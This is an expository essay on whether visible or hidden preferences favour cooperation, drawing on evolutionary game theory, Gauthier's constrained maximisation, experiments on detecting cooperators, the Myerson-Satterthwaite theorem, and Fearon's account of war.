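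In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, that gain is 1. Suppose the only worthwhile higher level fools naive agents half the time. If reaching it reduces an agent's payoff by 0.6, the effective cost is 1.2, and a deceiver in a population of naive cooperators averages 3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 2.9. Cooperation is stable, and nobody invests in deception. If the reduction is 0.3, the effective cost is 0.6, the deceiver averages 3.2, and no stable state exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle forever between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when deceivers are common and play is inefficient. In the coordination game, nobody gains by deviating when everyone chooses A, so that outcome is stable even if investing in deception takes nothing from an agent's payoff.

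Different levels of sophistication can coexist in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, suppose that 99% of agents each give up 1 point per game for the ability to beat the naive 1% every time. The sophisticated agents break even on average against each other and rarely meet a naive one, so they average −0.99 after subtracting that point. The naive agents also average −0.99 because they lose almost every game. The two types do equally well, but both average close to what an agent would get by losing every game, because nearly all agents give up a point for an ability they rarely use.

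This only partly answers Samuelson's objection, because agents of equal sophistication are still assumed to see each other's preferences perfectly. When Heller and Mohlin relaxed that assumption, so that undeceived agents saw each other's preferences only with some probability below 1, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was no longer stable, however much fitness agents had to give up to deceive others. In games like the coordination game, the efficient outcome remained stable at every level of observability.

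### Agents that treat outsiders differently

The handshake relies on incumbents not caring about the newcomers' type, even though they can see it. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, incumbents can't care about type because utility functions rank only combinations of actions. Herold and Kuzmics changed only this assumption, letting preferences also depend on the other player's type.

Incumbents who want any outsider to earn as little as possible can keep out newcomers who would cooperate more. Suppose each member of a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only 20% of the time with its own kind and earns 1.4 on average, but defects on every newcomer it recognises. When p, the probability of seeing an opponent's preferences, is close to 1, newcomers get about 1 from nearly everyone they meet. Newcomers with a handshake may cooperate fully with each other, but while they are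 rare, they meet too seldom for this to help. Herold and Kuzmics proved that, for p close enough to 1, hostile preferences of this kind can stabilise any outcome in which everyone behaves alike and earns more than the minimum an agent can guarantee itself, which is 1 in this game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, incumbents only need to recognise that someone is an outsider, because they defect whatever that outsider wants.

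Highly visible preferences thus favour agents that discriminate, but we can't infer much from this about whether a society will be productive or miserable. An efficient society whose members don't discriminate may also be less secure than it looks. Herold and Kuzmics describe how, in many games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, lookalikes could gradually replace the original members of such a society. The lookalikes treat everyone present just as the originals did, so they earn the same. They differ only in that they would do anything to maximise the payoff of a third type that hasn't yet arrived. Nothing selects against this preference until the third type appears, when it can take nearly 4 from each lookalike while giving nothing back.

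### Noise and the cost of recognition

The coordination game shows why Pardo's conclusion about slight visibility differs so much from that of Dekel and colleagues. Suppose agents always get a report on whether their partner is a newcomer, but the report is right only 60% of the time. Newcomers choose A whenever it says their partner is another newcomer. They now average 3.68 with each other. But they also mistake 40% of incumbents for newcomers and choose A against them, so they average only 1.2 with incumbents, while incumbents earn 2 with each other. A small group of newcomers meets mostly incumbents, so it loses far more from its mistakes than it gains from its successes. Newcomers would have to make up more than 62.5% of the population to come out ahead. In the original model, recognition is rare but never wrong, so newcomers make no such mistakes and any number of them can invade.

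Even when newcomers recognize each other perfectly, a small group of them gains very little. At p = 0.1, newcomers who make up 1% of the population meet each other in 1% of their games and gain 0.13 in each of those, an average advantage of 0.0013 per game. The invasion fails if looking for the sign and keeping two ways of playing lowers their payoff by more than that. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes this argument against the secret handshake in general. A strategy that imitates incumbents and also cooperates with its own kind is more complex than one that always takes the same action, and the penalty for the extra complexity can exceed the gain from cooperating.

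The same paper questions whether visible altruism or spite would survive even without handshakes. Most indirect evolutionary models assume that agents respond rationally to each other's preferences, but an agent that ignores those preferences can't be influenced by them. For example, the eager firm's rival in the previous section would earn 10 instead of 9 if it ignored the eagerness and kept making 4 units, and the eager firm would then earn less than an ordinary one. If agents can play fixed actions like this, altruistic or spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable possibility. If responding to others' preferences also takes more effort than following a habit, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always play its ordinary Nash equilibrium action.

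But an agent that relies on habits needs a separate one for each game, whereas a single utility function can guide it in all of them. In the paper's simulations, when each situation-specific rule carried a large enough penalty, the population moved back to agents that maximise a utility function and care, positively or negatively, about what others earn. The simulations assume that agents know each other's utility functions. The authors defend this assumption with results showing that players who meet repeatedly can learn these functions under certain conditions, but acknowledge that players often have reasons to deceive.

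### Preferences that last unseen

Unselfish preferences can survive even when nobody can see them, if agents with similar preferences meet more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ. For two types, A and B, σ is the probability that an A agent meets an A minus the probability that a B agent meets an A, when one of the types is very rare. It is 0 under random matching and 1 if every agent meets only its own type.

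Alger and Weibull allow any continuous utility function and find that one family stands out. Its members, which they call *homo moralis*, maximise

(1 − κ) × (what I earn) + κ × (what I would earn if the other did as I do).

The degree of morality, κ, ranges from 0 to 1. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule of acting as one would want everyone to act. Evolution favours a κ equal to σ, so selfish preferences are at a disadvantage in many situations when σ is above 0.

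In this Prisoner's Dilemma, *homo moralis* gets a utility of 3 from cooperating with a cooperator and 4(1 − κ) + κ = 4 − 3κ from defecting against one. It cooperates if κ is above 1/3, and the threshold is the same against a defector. One can calculate from family structure how often relatives share an inherited trait. Samuelson calculates σ as 1/2 for siblings in a simple model of inheritance, and gives a relatedness of 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Siblings with the favoured degree of morality would therefore cooperate in this game, but half-siblings and cousins would not.

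The payoffs of a rare selfish newcomer show why. Among siblings, half of its partners are selfish too. It earns 1 from them and 4 from the rest, averaging 2.5, less than the 3 that cooperators earn. Among half-siblings, only a quarter of its partners are selfish and it averages 3.25, so selfishness spreads. The cooperators in this model do well because their partners tend to share their preferences. They gain nothing from being seen, since no one adjusts to those preferences.

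Gamba found that unselfish preferences can also survive unseen when selfish agents hold mistaken beliefs that they never test. Two players take turns to stop a game or let it continue. If the first player stops at once, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. If the first continues and the second stops, they get 0 and 2. If the first stops at the next turn, they get 3 and 1, and if nobody stops, 2 and 4. Altruists, who want the largest total, always continue. Selfish players suspect that their partner won't continue, so they stop at the first opportunity and never find out whether they were right.

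If a share q of the population is altruistic and everyone plays each role half the time, altruists average 3q and selfish players 0.5 + q, so altruists do better once they exceed a quarter of the population. This advantage depends on selfish players having wrong beliefs, since a selfish player with correct beliefs would average 3.5 among altruists, more than the altruists' 3. Gamba's players learn only from what their own partners do, but a selfish player that experimented occasionally would discover its mistake.

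### Choosing whom to deal with

In Alger and Weibull's model, something outside the agents' control, such as kinship or geography, determines how often agents with the same preferences meet. But people also choose their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2023) let two agents leave their current partners for each other whenever both would do better, and ask which preferences then prevail.

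An agent that cares only about the total payoff can be exploited. In a task that pays 6 to the leader and 2 to the follower, or 1 to each if they fail to divide the roles, such an agent is as happy following as leading. A selfish partner can lead every time and keep 6, and the agent has no wish to leave because no other pair would produce more than 8. Purely selfish agents protect their own share, but they cannot sustain cooperation in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

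Wang and Wu find that two kinds of preference avoid both problems when types are visible. An agent of the first kind wants above all to produce the largest total with its partner and, among the ways of doing so, prefers those that give it a larger share. If it always has to follow, it can leave its partner for another of its kind, and the two can toss a coin over who leads, so that each expects a payoff of 4. An agent of the second kind values only interactions with its own type, and within those it wants the largest total. Wang and Wu call this parochialism. The priorities have to be strict, because any preference that instead adds weighted amounts of selfishness and concern for the total does worse than a competitor in some game.

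These two kinds of agent behave differently when types are hidden. Agents now see only public labels and know what mix of types bears each label, so an agent that wants to leave a bad partner must consider who might accept its offer. A fair-minded agent looking for another to share the roles with may attract someone who accepts and then plays differently, and that risk can keep it with its present partner. A parochial agent gets no utility from a partner of another type, so it loses no utility by trying to leave one. It therefore keeps searching until the labels separate its own type from others well enough for agents of that type to work together efficiently. Wang and Wu show that parochial agents earn at least as much as any competitor even though nobody directly observes anyone's preferences. In Dekel and colleagues' model, hidden preferences make inefficient equilibria stable, because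 agents cannot choose their partners and their actions don't reveal their preferences. Wang and Wu's agents can search without losing utility or time, so how far the result holds for slower or more burdensome searches remains open.

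## How reliably cooperators must be recognised

Wang and Wu's agents can keep changing partners until they find partners like themselves. Someone who gets only one chance with a partner has to judge that partner in advance, and will sometimes be wrong. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier worked out how accurate these judgments must be for it to be rational to become a cooperator.

### Gauthier's argument

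Gauthier was answering the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who makes agreements when they benefit him and breaks them when that benefits him more. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, reconstructs Gauthier's answer as a comparison between two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser, such as the Foole, chooses the best response to whatever others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to be like herself, provided the result would be nearly fair and efficient, and behaves like a straightforward maximiser towards everyone else. The two may have the same utility function but follow different decision rules, so others need to recognise which rule a person follows.

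Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and cooperating alone 0. If nobody can tell constrained maximisers from people like the Foole, the Foole is right to defect. Others treat him the same whichever kind he is, so he does better by taking 1 instead of 2/3 from anyone who cooperates. If everyone can tell them apart perfectly, constrained maximisers never cooperate with him, so he gets 1/3 from every meeting while they get 2/3 from each other. Translucent people fall between these extremes, because others can judge their disposition "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork".

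For translucent people, the answer depends on three probabilities. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers, or cooperators, in the population. Let p be the probability that two cooperators who meet recognise each other, which is narrower than observability. Let q be the probability that a cooperator fails to recognise an exploiter who has recognised her.

Mutual defection gives everyone a baseline of 1/3. A cooperator gains another 1/3 if she meets a fellow cooperator and they recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses 1/3 if she meets an exploiter who fools her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Her expected payoff is therefore

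1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

An exploiter gains 2/3 over the baseline whenever he fools a cooperator, so he expects

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The cooperator expects more if rp is greater than (1 + r)q, which is the same as

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

Gauthier left out the case where a cooperator mistakes another cooperator for an exploiter and defects while the other cooperates. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) added this accidental exploitation to the argument. With the payoffs used here, the condition keeps the same form if p is the probability that a cooperator trusts another cooperator and q the probability that she trusts an exploiter. If she recognises cooperators and exploiters equally reliably, we can also work out how often she has to be right.

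| Share of cooperators (r) | p/q must exceed | Judgments that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 1% | 101 | 99% |

The threshold rises as cooperators become rare because a cooperator then has few chances to gain from recognising other cooperators and many chances to be fooled. When cooperators make up 10% of the population, she meets nine exploiters for every fellow cooperator. Even if nearly everyone cooperates, the ratio has to be above 2, since an exploiter gains twice as much from fooling a cooperator as a cooperator gains when she and another recognise each other.

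The required ratio also depends on the payoffs. If cooperating takes c from the cooperator and gives b to the partner, the condition becomes p/q > 1 + c/(r(b − c)). In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, c is 1 and b is 3, so p/q only has to exceed 2 when half the population cooperates.

A person can also be too visibly cooperative. Gauthier called people broadly compliant if they will accept any arrangement that leaves them better off than no cooperation. Others who notice this will offer them very little. He therefore required constrained maximisers to be narrowly compliant, meaning they cooperate only on terms close to fair.

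### A conscience that shows

Gauthier's argument doesn't explain why dispositions should be visible at all. The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions reveal them. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) begins with the blush, which can embarrass a liar but also makes a known blusher easier to trust. In Frank's model, tastes develop according to how well they help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive. One such taste is a conscience, which, like the dislike of exploiting cooperators in the earlier examples, can make keeping a promise the best response even after the partner has kept his.

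Frank developed the idea in *Passions within Reason* (1988). *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) describes a version that combines his work with Jack Hirshleifer's. In this version, feelings such as sympathy and gratitude move people to be generous and also produce facial expressions and gestures that are hard to fake.

Frank's model predicts a stable mix of honest and dishonest people, because inspecting others takes effort. Suppose the payoffs are again 4, 3, 1 and 0, and an honest person can give up 0.6 to inspect potential partners and be sure of finding an honest one. She then earns 2.4. If she takes the first partner she meets, she earns on average 3 times the honest share of the population, so inspecting is worthwhile only if that share is below 80%.

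If 90% of people are honest, nobody inspects. The dishonest average 3.7 and the honest 2.7, so dishonesty spreads. If 70% are honest, the honest all inspect and pair off with each other. The dishonest are left to pair with each other and earn 1, so honesty spreads. The population settles at 80% honest. That figure would be higher if inspection took less from the inspector's payoff (90% if it took 0.3), but some dishonest people would always survive, because nobody would inspect in an entirely honest population.

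Gauthier treats r as a feature of the population that each person takes as given, while Frank makes it depend on how hard people are to read. Frank also argued that people should put more effort into scrutiny when cheats do more damage. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* points out that, by the same reasoning, cheats should put more effort into manipulation when they gain more from cheating.

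### Why not just look like a cooperator?

Someone who looked like a cooperator but wasn't one would do better than either of Gauthier's types. The game theorist Ken Binmore accuses both Gauthier and Frank of the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he notes that Charles Darwin considered and rejected the idea that people's involuntary expressions reliably reveal their dispositions, and that newspapers are full of reports of successful deceit.

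The newspapers show only that q is above 0, which Gauthier accepts, since his condition allows for some successful deception. Samuelson's worry about mimics is more serious, because it implies that q won't stay low. Manson and colleagues observe that making the sign harder for exploiters to produce isn't enough, because any mutation that removed the extra difficulty would spread. But they also cite work suggesting that a continuing arms race between deceivers and sceptics could leave frequent cooperation and only occasional exploitation. Gauthier responded that people need to cultivate their ability to detect insincerity. He thought it would be irrational to neglect this ability, even though constraint would then look irrational.

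Another objection is that it may be rational to defect once a partner has cooperated. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes a two-step argument that it is rational to acquire a cooperative disposition and, once you have it, to act on it. The second step is harder to defend, because after the partner has cooperated, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 2/3. Gauthier would say that anyone who defects then was never a constrained maximiser, and that partners would often have seen this beforehand. That gives people a good reason to want a disposition they can't drop, but it doesn't show that someone who could drop it would be irrational to do so. Schelling's house buyer solved the same problem with a bet he couldn't cancel.

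It is also unclear whether people can choose their dispositions. This is less of a problem for Frank's account, since a conscience can develop without anyone choosing to have one. Gauthier's argument does require a choice, and Franssen argues that it works only for a single person entering a population of non-rational actors who follow fixed rules. If everyone chooses at once, r depends on what they all choose. If p/q is 4, for example, a person gains by becoming a cooperator if and only if more than a third of the population does the same. Choosing a disposition is then an assurance game, and good recognition alone won't get people to the better equilibrium.

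### Can people tell who will cooperate?

In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise cooperators. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and told them they would play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, in the same proportions as Gauthier's. The groups talked for 30 minutes, and people could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. Each person then predicted what the other two would do. The 198 predictions were right more often than would be expected by chance.

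*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and pools them with this one and two others, for a total of 702 participants. One of the new studies found no accuracy, while another found a large effect. In the pooled data, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If people made both kinds of mistake equally often, they would be right about 60% of the time, and p/q would be about 1.5. But they predicted cooperation too often, which lowers the ratio. For example, people who trusted 80% of cooperators would trust about 65% of defectors, for a ratio of about 1.2.

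These figures leave out participants who openly said they would defect. In every known case, their partners believed them and were right, so including them would raise the accuracy. But participants in all six studies knew about the game while they talked, so their accuracy may have come from spotting insincere promises rather than reading character.

Manson and colleagues removed that possibility by having 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them about the game. The students got 109 of 206 guesses right, when chance would have given them 108. Most seem to have projected their own intentions, because 87% of their guesses matched what they had done to the other person. In one analysis, they expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of callous and manipulative traits. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to untrustworthiness,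 including crossing the arms and touching the face, didn't predict who defected. People who watched videos of the conversations did slightly better than the students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Faces seem to reveal even less. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, asked 422 people around the world to guess the choices of 94 students. Some raters saw a photo or a two- or three-second silent video, taken just before the student chose. Others saw only a gender label or an identification number. Overall, raters correctly identified 59.8% of the cooperators but only 44.8% of the defectors. They would have done much better by guessing that everyone would cooperate, as 74.5% of the students did.

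Raters who saw a photo or video were no more accurate than those who saw only the gender label. They expected women to cooperate more than men, and women did (86% against 61%), but gender is a poor guide to what any individual will do. Raters predicted the second round more accurately once they knew what the students and their partners had done in the first.

In Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, 300 raters judged from neutral photographs whether people had cooperated, knowing that half of them had. They were right 50.8% of the time, which isn't significantly better than chance.

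| Study | What people had to go on | Judges | Right | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks and colleagues, six studies pooled | Conversation before an announced game | 702 | About 60%, if both kinds of mistake are equally common | 50% |
| Manson and colleagues | Conversation before an unannounced game | 103 | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Manson and colleagues | Video of the conversation, without knowing about the game | 70 | 55.7% | 51.4% |
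| Schniter and Shields | Number, gender label, photo or short video | 422 | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Lohse and colleagues | Photo | 300 | 50.8% | 50% |

Research on trustworthiness, which is closely related to cooperation, has found similar results. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022), 131 students decided whether to send money to people shown in photographs. The experimenters tripled the money, and the recipients had already decided how much they would return. The students were no more likely to send money to those who returned more. In a second study, 266 students tried to predict who was trustworthy and did no better. Earlier studies had reported about 55% accuracy, but many used the same set of photographs, and some used faces chosen because people had judged them most accurately before.

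Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) are a little more positive in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*. Their meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy a face looks and how trustworthy its owner is, and an effect of 0.27 for how well people judge faces. They still thought this was unlikely to be of practical use. Over and Cook note that first impressions are rarely accurate but still influence hiring, criminal sentencing and elections.

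The people who correctly predicted that a stranger would cooperate may have recognised a habit that would disappear with experience, rather than the lasting disposition that Gauthier's argument needs. Binmore points out that somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma, but that in experiments on contributing to a public good, about 90% end up contributing nothing after enough practice. He thinks beginners are following habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again and can punish those who cheat.

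Even if we take the predictions at face value, they fall short of Gauthier's condition. With his payoffs, the ratio p/q has to be above 3 when half the population cooperates, and above 2 whatever the share of cooperators. The ratio is about 1.03 in the study by Lohse and colleagues and 1.08 in the one by Schniter and Shields. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, it is at most about 1.5 in the pooled conversation studies, and only 1.9 at the top of the confidence interval.

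Weak recognition could be enough if cooperation were more valuable. When half the population cooperates, a ratio of 1.5 is enough if cooperating gives the partner more than five times what it takes from the cooperator. In Gauthier's example, it gives the partner twice what it takes. A ratio of 1.08 would require the partner to gain about 25 times what the cooperator loses. Cooperators could also improve their odds by trusting people only when they feel sure, since Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that people were more confident in their correct predictions.

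## What hidden preferences cost bargainers

A buyer and a seller who misjudge each other risk losing a sale that both want. Each has a reservation value, the worst price they would still accept, and can get a better deal by making that limit look tighter than it is. If both exaggerate, there may be no price that fits both claims, even when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

### A game of sealed offers

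Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied this problem in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A seller owns an object worth c to her and v to a buyer. Each knows only their own valuation and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

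In one equilibrium, a buyer with valuation v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with valuation c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a valuation of 0.8 therefore offers about 0.62. If he offered the full 0.8, he would get the object 82.5% of the time instead of 55%, but he would pay more for it, and his expected gain would fall from 0.151 to 0.113.

A seller who values the good at 0.6 asks for 0.65, so she and this buyer don't trade, although any price between 0.6 and 0.8 would have benefited both. In general, a buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's valuation v exceeds the seller's valuation c by at least 1/4.

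If they traded whenever v was above c, their expected gain would be 1/6. The difference d = v − c has density 1 − d when it is positive, so trading only when d is at least 1/4 yields

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64,

which is about 84% of 1/6. Of the pairs who could gain from trading, 44% fail to do so, but they forgo only 16% of the possible gains because they are the pairs with the least to gain.

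The game also has much worse equilibria. In one, the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks for 1, so they never trade. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many equilibria, whose efficiency ranges from zero to the best achievable. People seem to avoid the bad ones. In the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large part of the gains from trade and behaved roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts.

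### Why no procedure avoids the loss

A different procedure, such as several rounds of offers or a neutral mediator, might seem able to recover the missing 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can. No procedure leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, if all of these conditions hold:

- Each party knows their own valuation but not the other's, and the two valuations are statistically independent.
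- Each valuation can fall anywhere in some range, with positive probability density throughout, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both parties care only about their expected gains, and the value of money to them doesn't depend on who has the object.
- Both pursue their own interest, so their behaviour forms an equilibrium.
- Either can refuse to take part, so each must expect not to lose, given their own valuation.
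- Nobody else contributes money, so the seller receives only what the buyer pays.

The proof first shows that it is enough to examine mediators to whom honesty is a best response. Given any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their valuations in confidence and then make the moves they would have made in that game. Neither party would gain by lying, because a party who could gain that way could also have gained by acting differently in the original game.

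The parties will report their valuations honestly only if they can't gain more by lying. A buyer can report a valuation slightly below his true one. The mediator then treats him like a buyer with that lower valuation, but the object, if he gets it, is worth slightly more to him than to that buyer. To keep him honest, the mediator must let his expected gain rise with his valuation at a rate equal to his chance of getting the object.

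In the uniform example, efficient trade would give a buyer with valuation v the object with probability v, because the seller's valuation is lower with that probability. The buyer's expected gain must then be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also get 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

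The condition on probability density matters because gaps between possible valuations can make lying pointless. Suppose the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. They can agree to trade at a price of 2 if both are willing. This produces every worthwhile trade, and nobody gains by lying. Once every value in between is possible, however unlikely, no procedure is fully efficient. A textbook account, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, cites work by Preston McAfee showing that the result can also fail for goods traded in continuously variable amounts.

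Visible preferences remove the condition that neither party knows the other's valuation. Neither can then misstate their valuation undetected, so neither needs a reward for honesty, and they can trade at any price between c and v. Sometimes every worthwhile trade takes place even if only one side's valuation is visible. A buyer who knows c and can name a final price will offer just over c whenever v is higher, though the seller then gains almost nothing. But if the seller names the final price without knowing v, knowing c doesn't help the buyer. The seller does best to ask for (1 + c)/2, and a quarter of the gains from trade are lost.

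Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker who controls the trade and maximises his profit. He would offer the seller v − 1/2 and charge the buyer c + 1/2, which rules out even more trades than sealed offers do.

| Arrangement | They trade when v exceeds c by | Pairs with something to gain who trade | Possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both valuations visible | Any amount | 100% | 100% |
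| Sealed offers, linear equilibrium | At least 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Seller names a final price without knowing v | At least (1 − c)/2 | 50% | 75% |
| Broker maximises his own profit | At least 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

When both valuations are hidden, no procedure can do better here than the linear equilibrium. The loss shrinks when there are more buyers and sellers, as Gresik and Satterthwaite showed in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*.

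### How much real bargainers lose

Actual bargaining can fall well short of this theoretical best. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) analysed about 265,000 negotiations that followed wholesale used-car auctions in the United States. In 17–24% of them, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, but they still failed to agree. These failures wasted 12–23% of the available gains. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) estimated that for the median product on eBay, 37% of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the good more.

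The theorem explains little of the loss in the car market. Larsen estimated that hidden valuations would cost about $9–59 per car even under the best possible procedure, while actual bargaining over dealers' cars lost a further $377–1,123. The bargainers may have settled into a wasteful equilibrium, or alternating offers may be a poor procedure. Hidden valuations could still be partly responsible for the further loss, since parties who knew each other's limits would have less reason to haggle until the deal collapsed, but the data don't show how much visibility would recover.

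Bargainers can also realise more of the gains than the theorem allows in any equilibrium. In Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, people did this when they talked before playing the sealed-offer game, especially if they talked face to face. They did it by settling on a single price that reflected both valuations. The theorem assumes that people will misstate their valuations whenever it benefits them, but some evidently don't. Saran, in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, accounts for the high efficiency by assuming that a small share of people always tell the truth.

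### Delay as proof of strength

A bargainer may be able to prove a limit by waiting when stating it isn't enough. Suppose the owner of the painting would sell for 60, and the buyer's limit is either 100 or 80. They normally split the surplus evenly, so the buyer pays 80 if the owner believes the limit is 100, and 70 if she believes it is 80. Every buyer would therefore like to claim the lower limit.

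Now suppose each week of delay reduces the value of the deal to both parties by a tenth. A buyer with a limit of 100 gains 20 by paying 80 today. If he waited four weeks to pay 70, his gain of 30 would shrink to 19.7, so he buys at once. A buyer with a limit of 80 gains nothing by paying 80, so he waits, and the owner can infer his limit from the delay. When he then pays 70, his gain is worth 6.6, instead of the 10 he would have gained if the owner had known his limit from the start. The owner loses the same amount. If each week of delay reduced the value by a fifth, the owner could infer his limit after two weeks, but the buyer and owner would still lose about a third of the surplus.

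*Bargaining with incomplete information* analyses a richer model in which both sides reveal information gradually, and faster when they have more to lose by waiting. Impatient bargainers usually do worse in this model, but the paper cites a two-period model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which a player can benefit from having more to lose by waiting.

### Wars that both sides would rather settle

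War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement should be better for both. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two players dividing $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each wrongly expected certain victory, each would demand at least $80, and no split would satisfy both.

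They can also end up fighting when they agree about the odds. Suppose A can make a final demand of B, and fighting would cost B either $20 or $5, but A doesn't know which. If A demands $55, B is left with $45 and accepts in either case. If A demands $70, B is left with $30 and accepts only if fighting would cost it $20. A gets $30 on average from a war, so it prefers to demand $70 if it thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that B's cost is $20. If A puts that chance at 70%, it demands $70 and accepts a 30% risk of war.

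Fearon's main question is why A can't simply ask. Both types of B would claim to have little to lose, because that claim would bring a smaller demand, so A learns nothing from it. Hidden information causes war only when combined with this incentive to misrepresent it. B can be more convincing by taking a step that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but often such steps are informative only because they make war more likely.

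In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" whatever Russia intended. The German chancellor concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that Britain's foreign secretary may therefore have realised too late that he needed to give a stronger warning.

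Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia might have compromised if it had also known about the army's improvement, but it had no reason to believe Japanese boasts.

Visible preferences would not prevent every such war. Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't always commit to keeping a bargain once breaking it becomes profitable. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

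### Trades across issues

When bargainers have several issues to settle, hidden preferences can also lead them to a poor deal. Suppose a client and a supplier have to agree on a delivery date and a payment date. The client values getting its preferred delivery date at 80 and its preferred payment date at 20, and the supplier's values are reversed. Each gets 50 if they meet halfway on both issues, but 80 if each concedes the issue it cares about less.

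They may miss this trade even if neither is trying to deceive the other. A client who assumes the supplier shares its priorities will think the trade offers the supplier only 20, and may never propose it. Psychologists call this assumption of directly opposed interests the fixed-pie belief. Either side can correct it without revealing its reservation value, since the supplier can say that payment matters more without saying how bad a deal it would accept.

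Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most negotiators begin with this belief. Those who judged the other side's interests more accurately did better, and those who learned about them early earned more than those who learned late. Most learning happened in the first few minutes. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, they concluded that starting with the wrong belief matters less than discovering early that it is wrong.

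Some negotiators even fail to notice when they want the same thing. In a study described in *Negotiation*'s *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003), 39% of pairs missed the outcome they both preferred on at least one of two issues where their preferences matched. Many who did agree on it believed they had beaten the other side. A concession can also look less valuable because an opponent made it. Thompson and Loewenstein point out in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992) that refusing to concede leads to an impasse, yet negotiators get little credit for conceding.

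### Knowing everything and still disagreeing

Parties who know each other's preferences exactly can see which deals would benefit both, but they still have to choose one. Suppose two agents must independently choose the same plan, or both get nothing. Plan A gives the first agent 4 and the second 1, while plan B gives each of them 2. Plan A has the larger total, plan B is more equal, and tossing a coin between them would maximise the product of their expected payoffs, a criterion the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. If the first agent insists on the largest total and the second on equality, both get 0.

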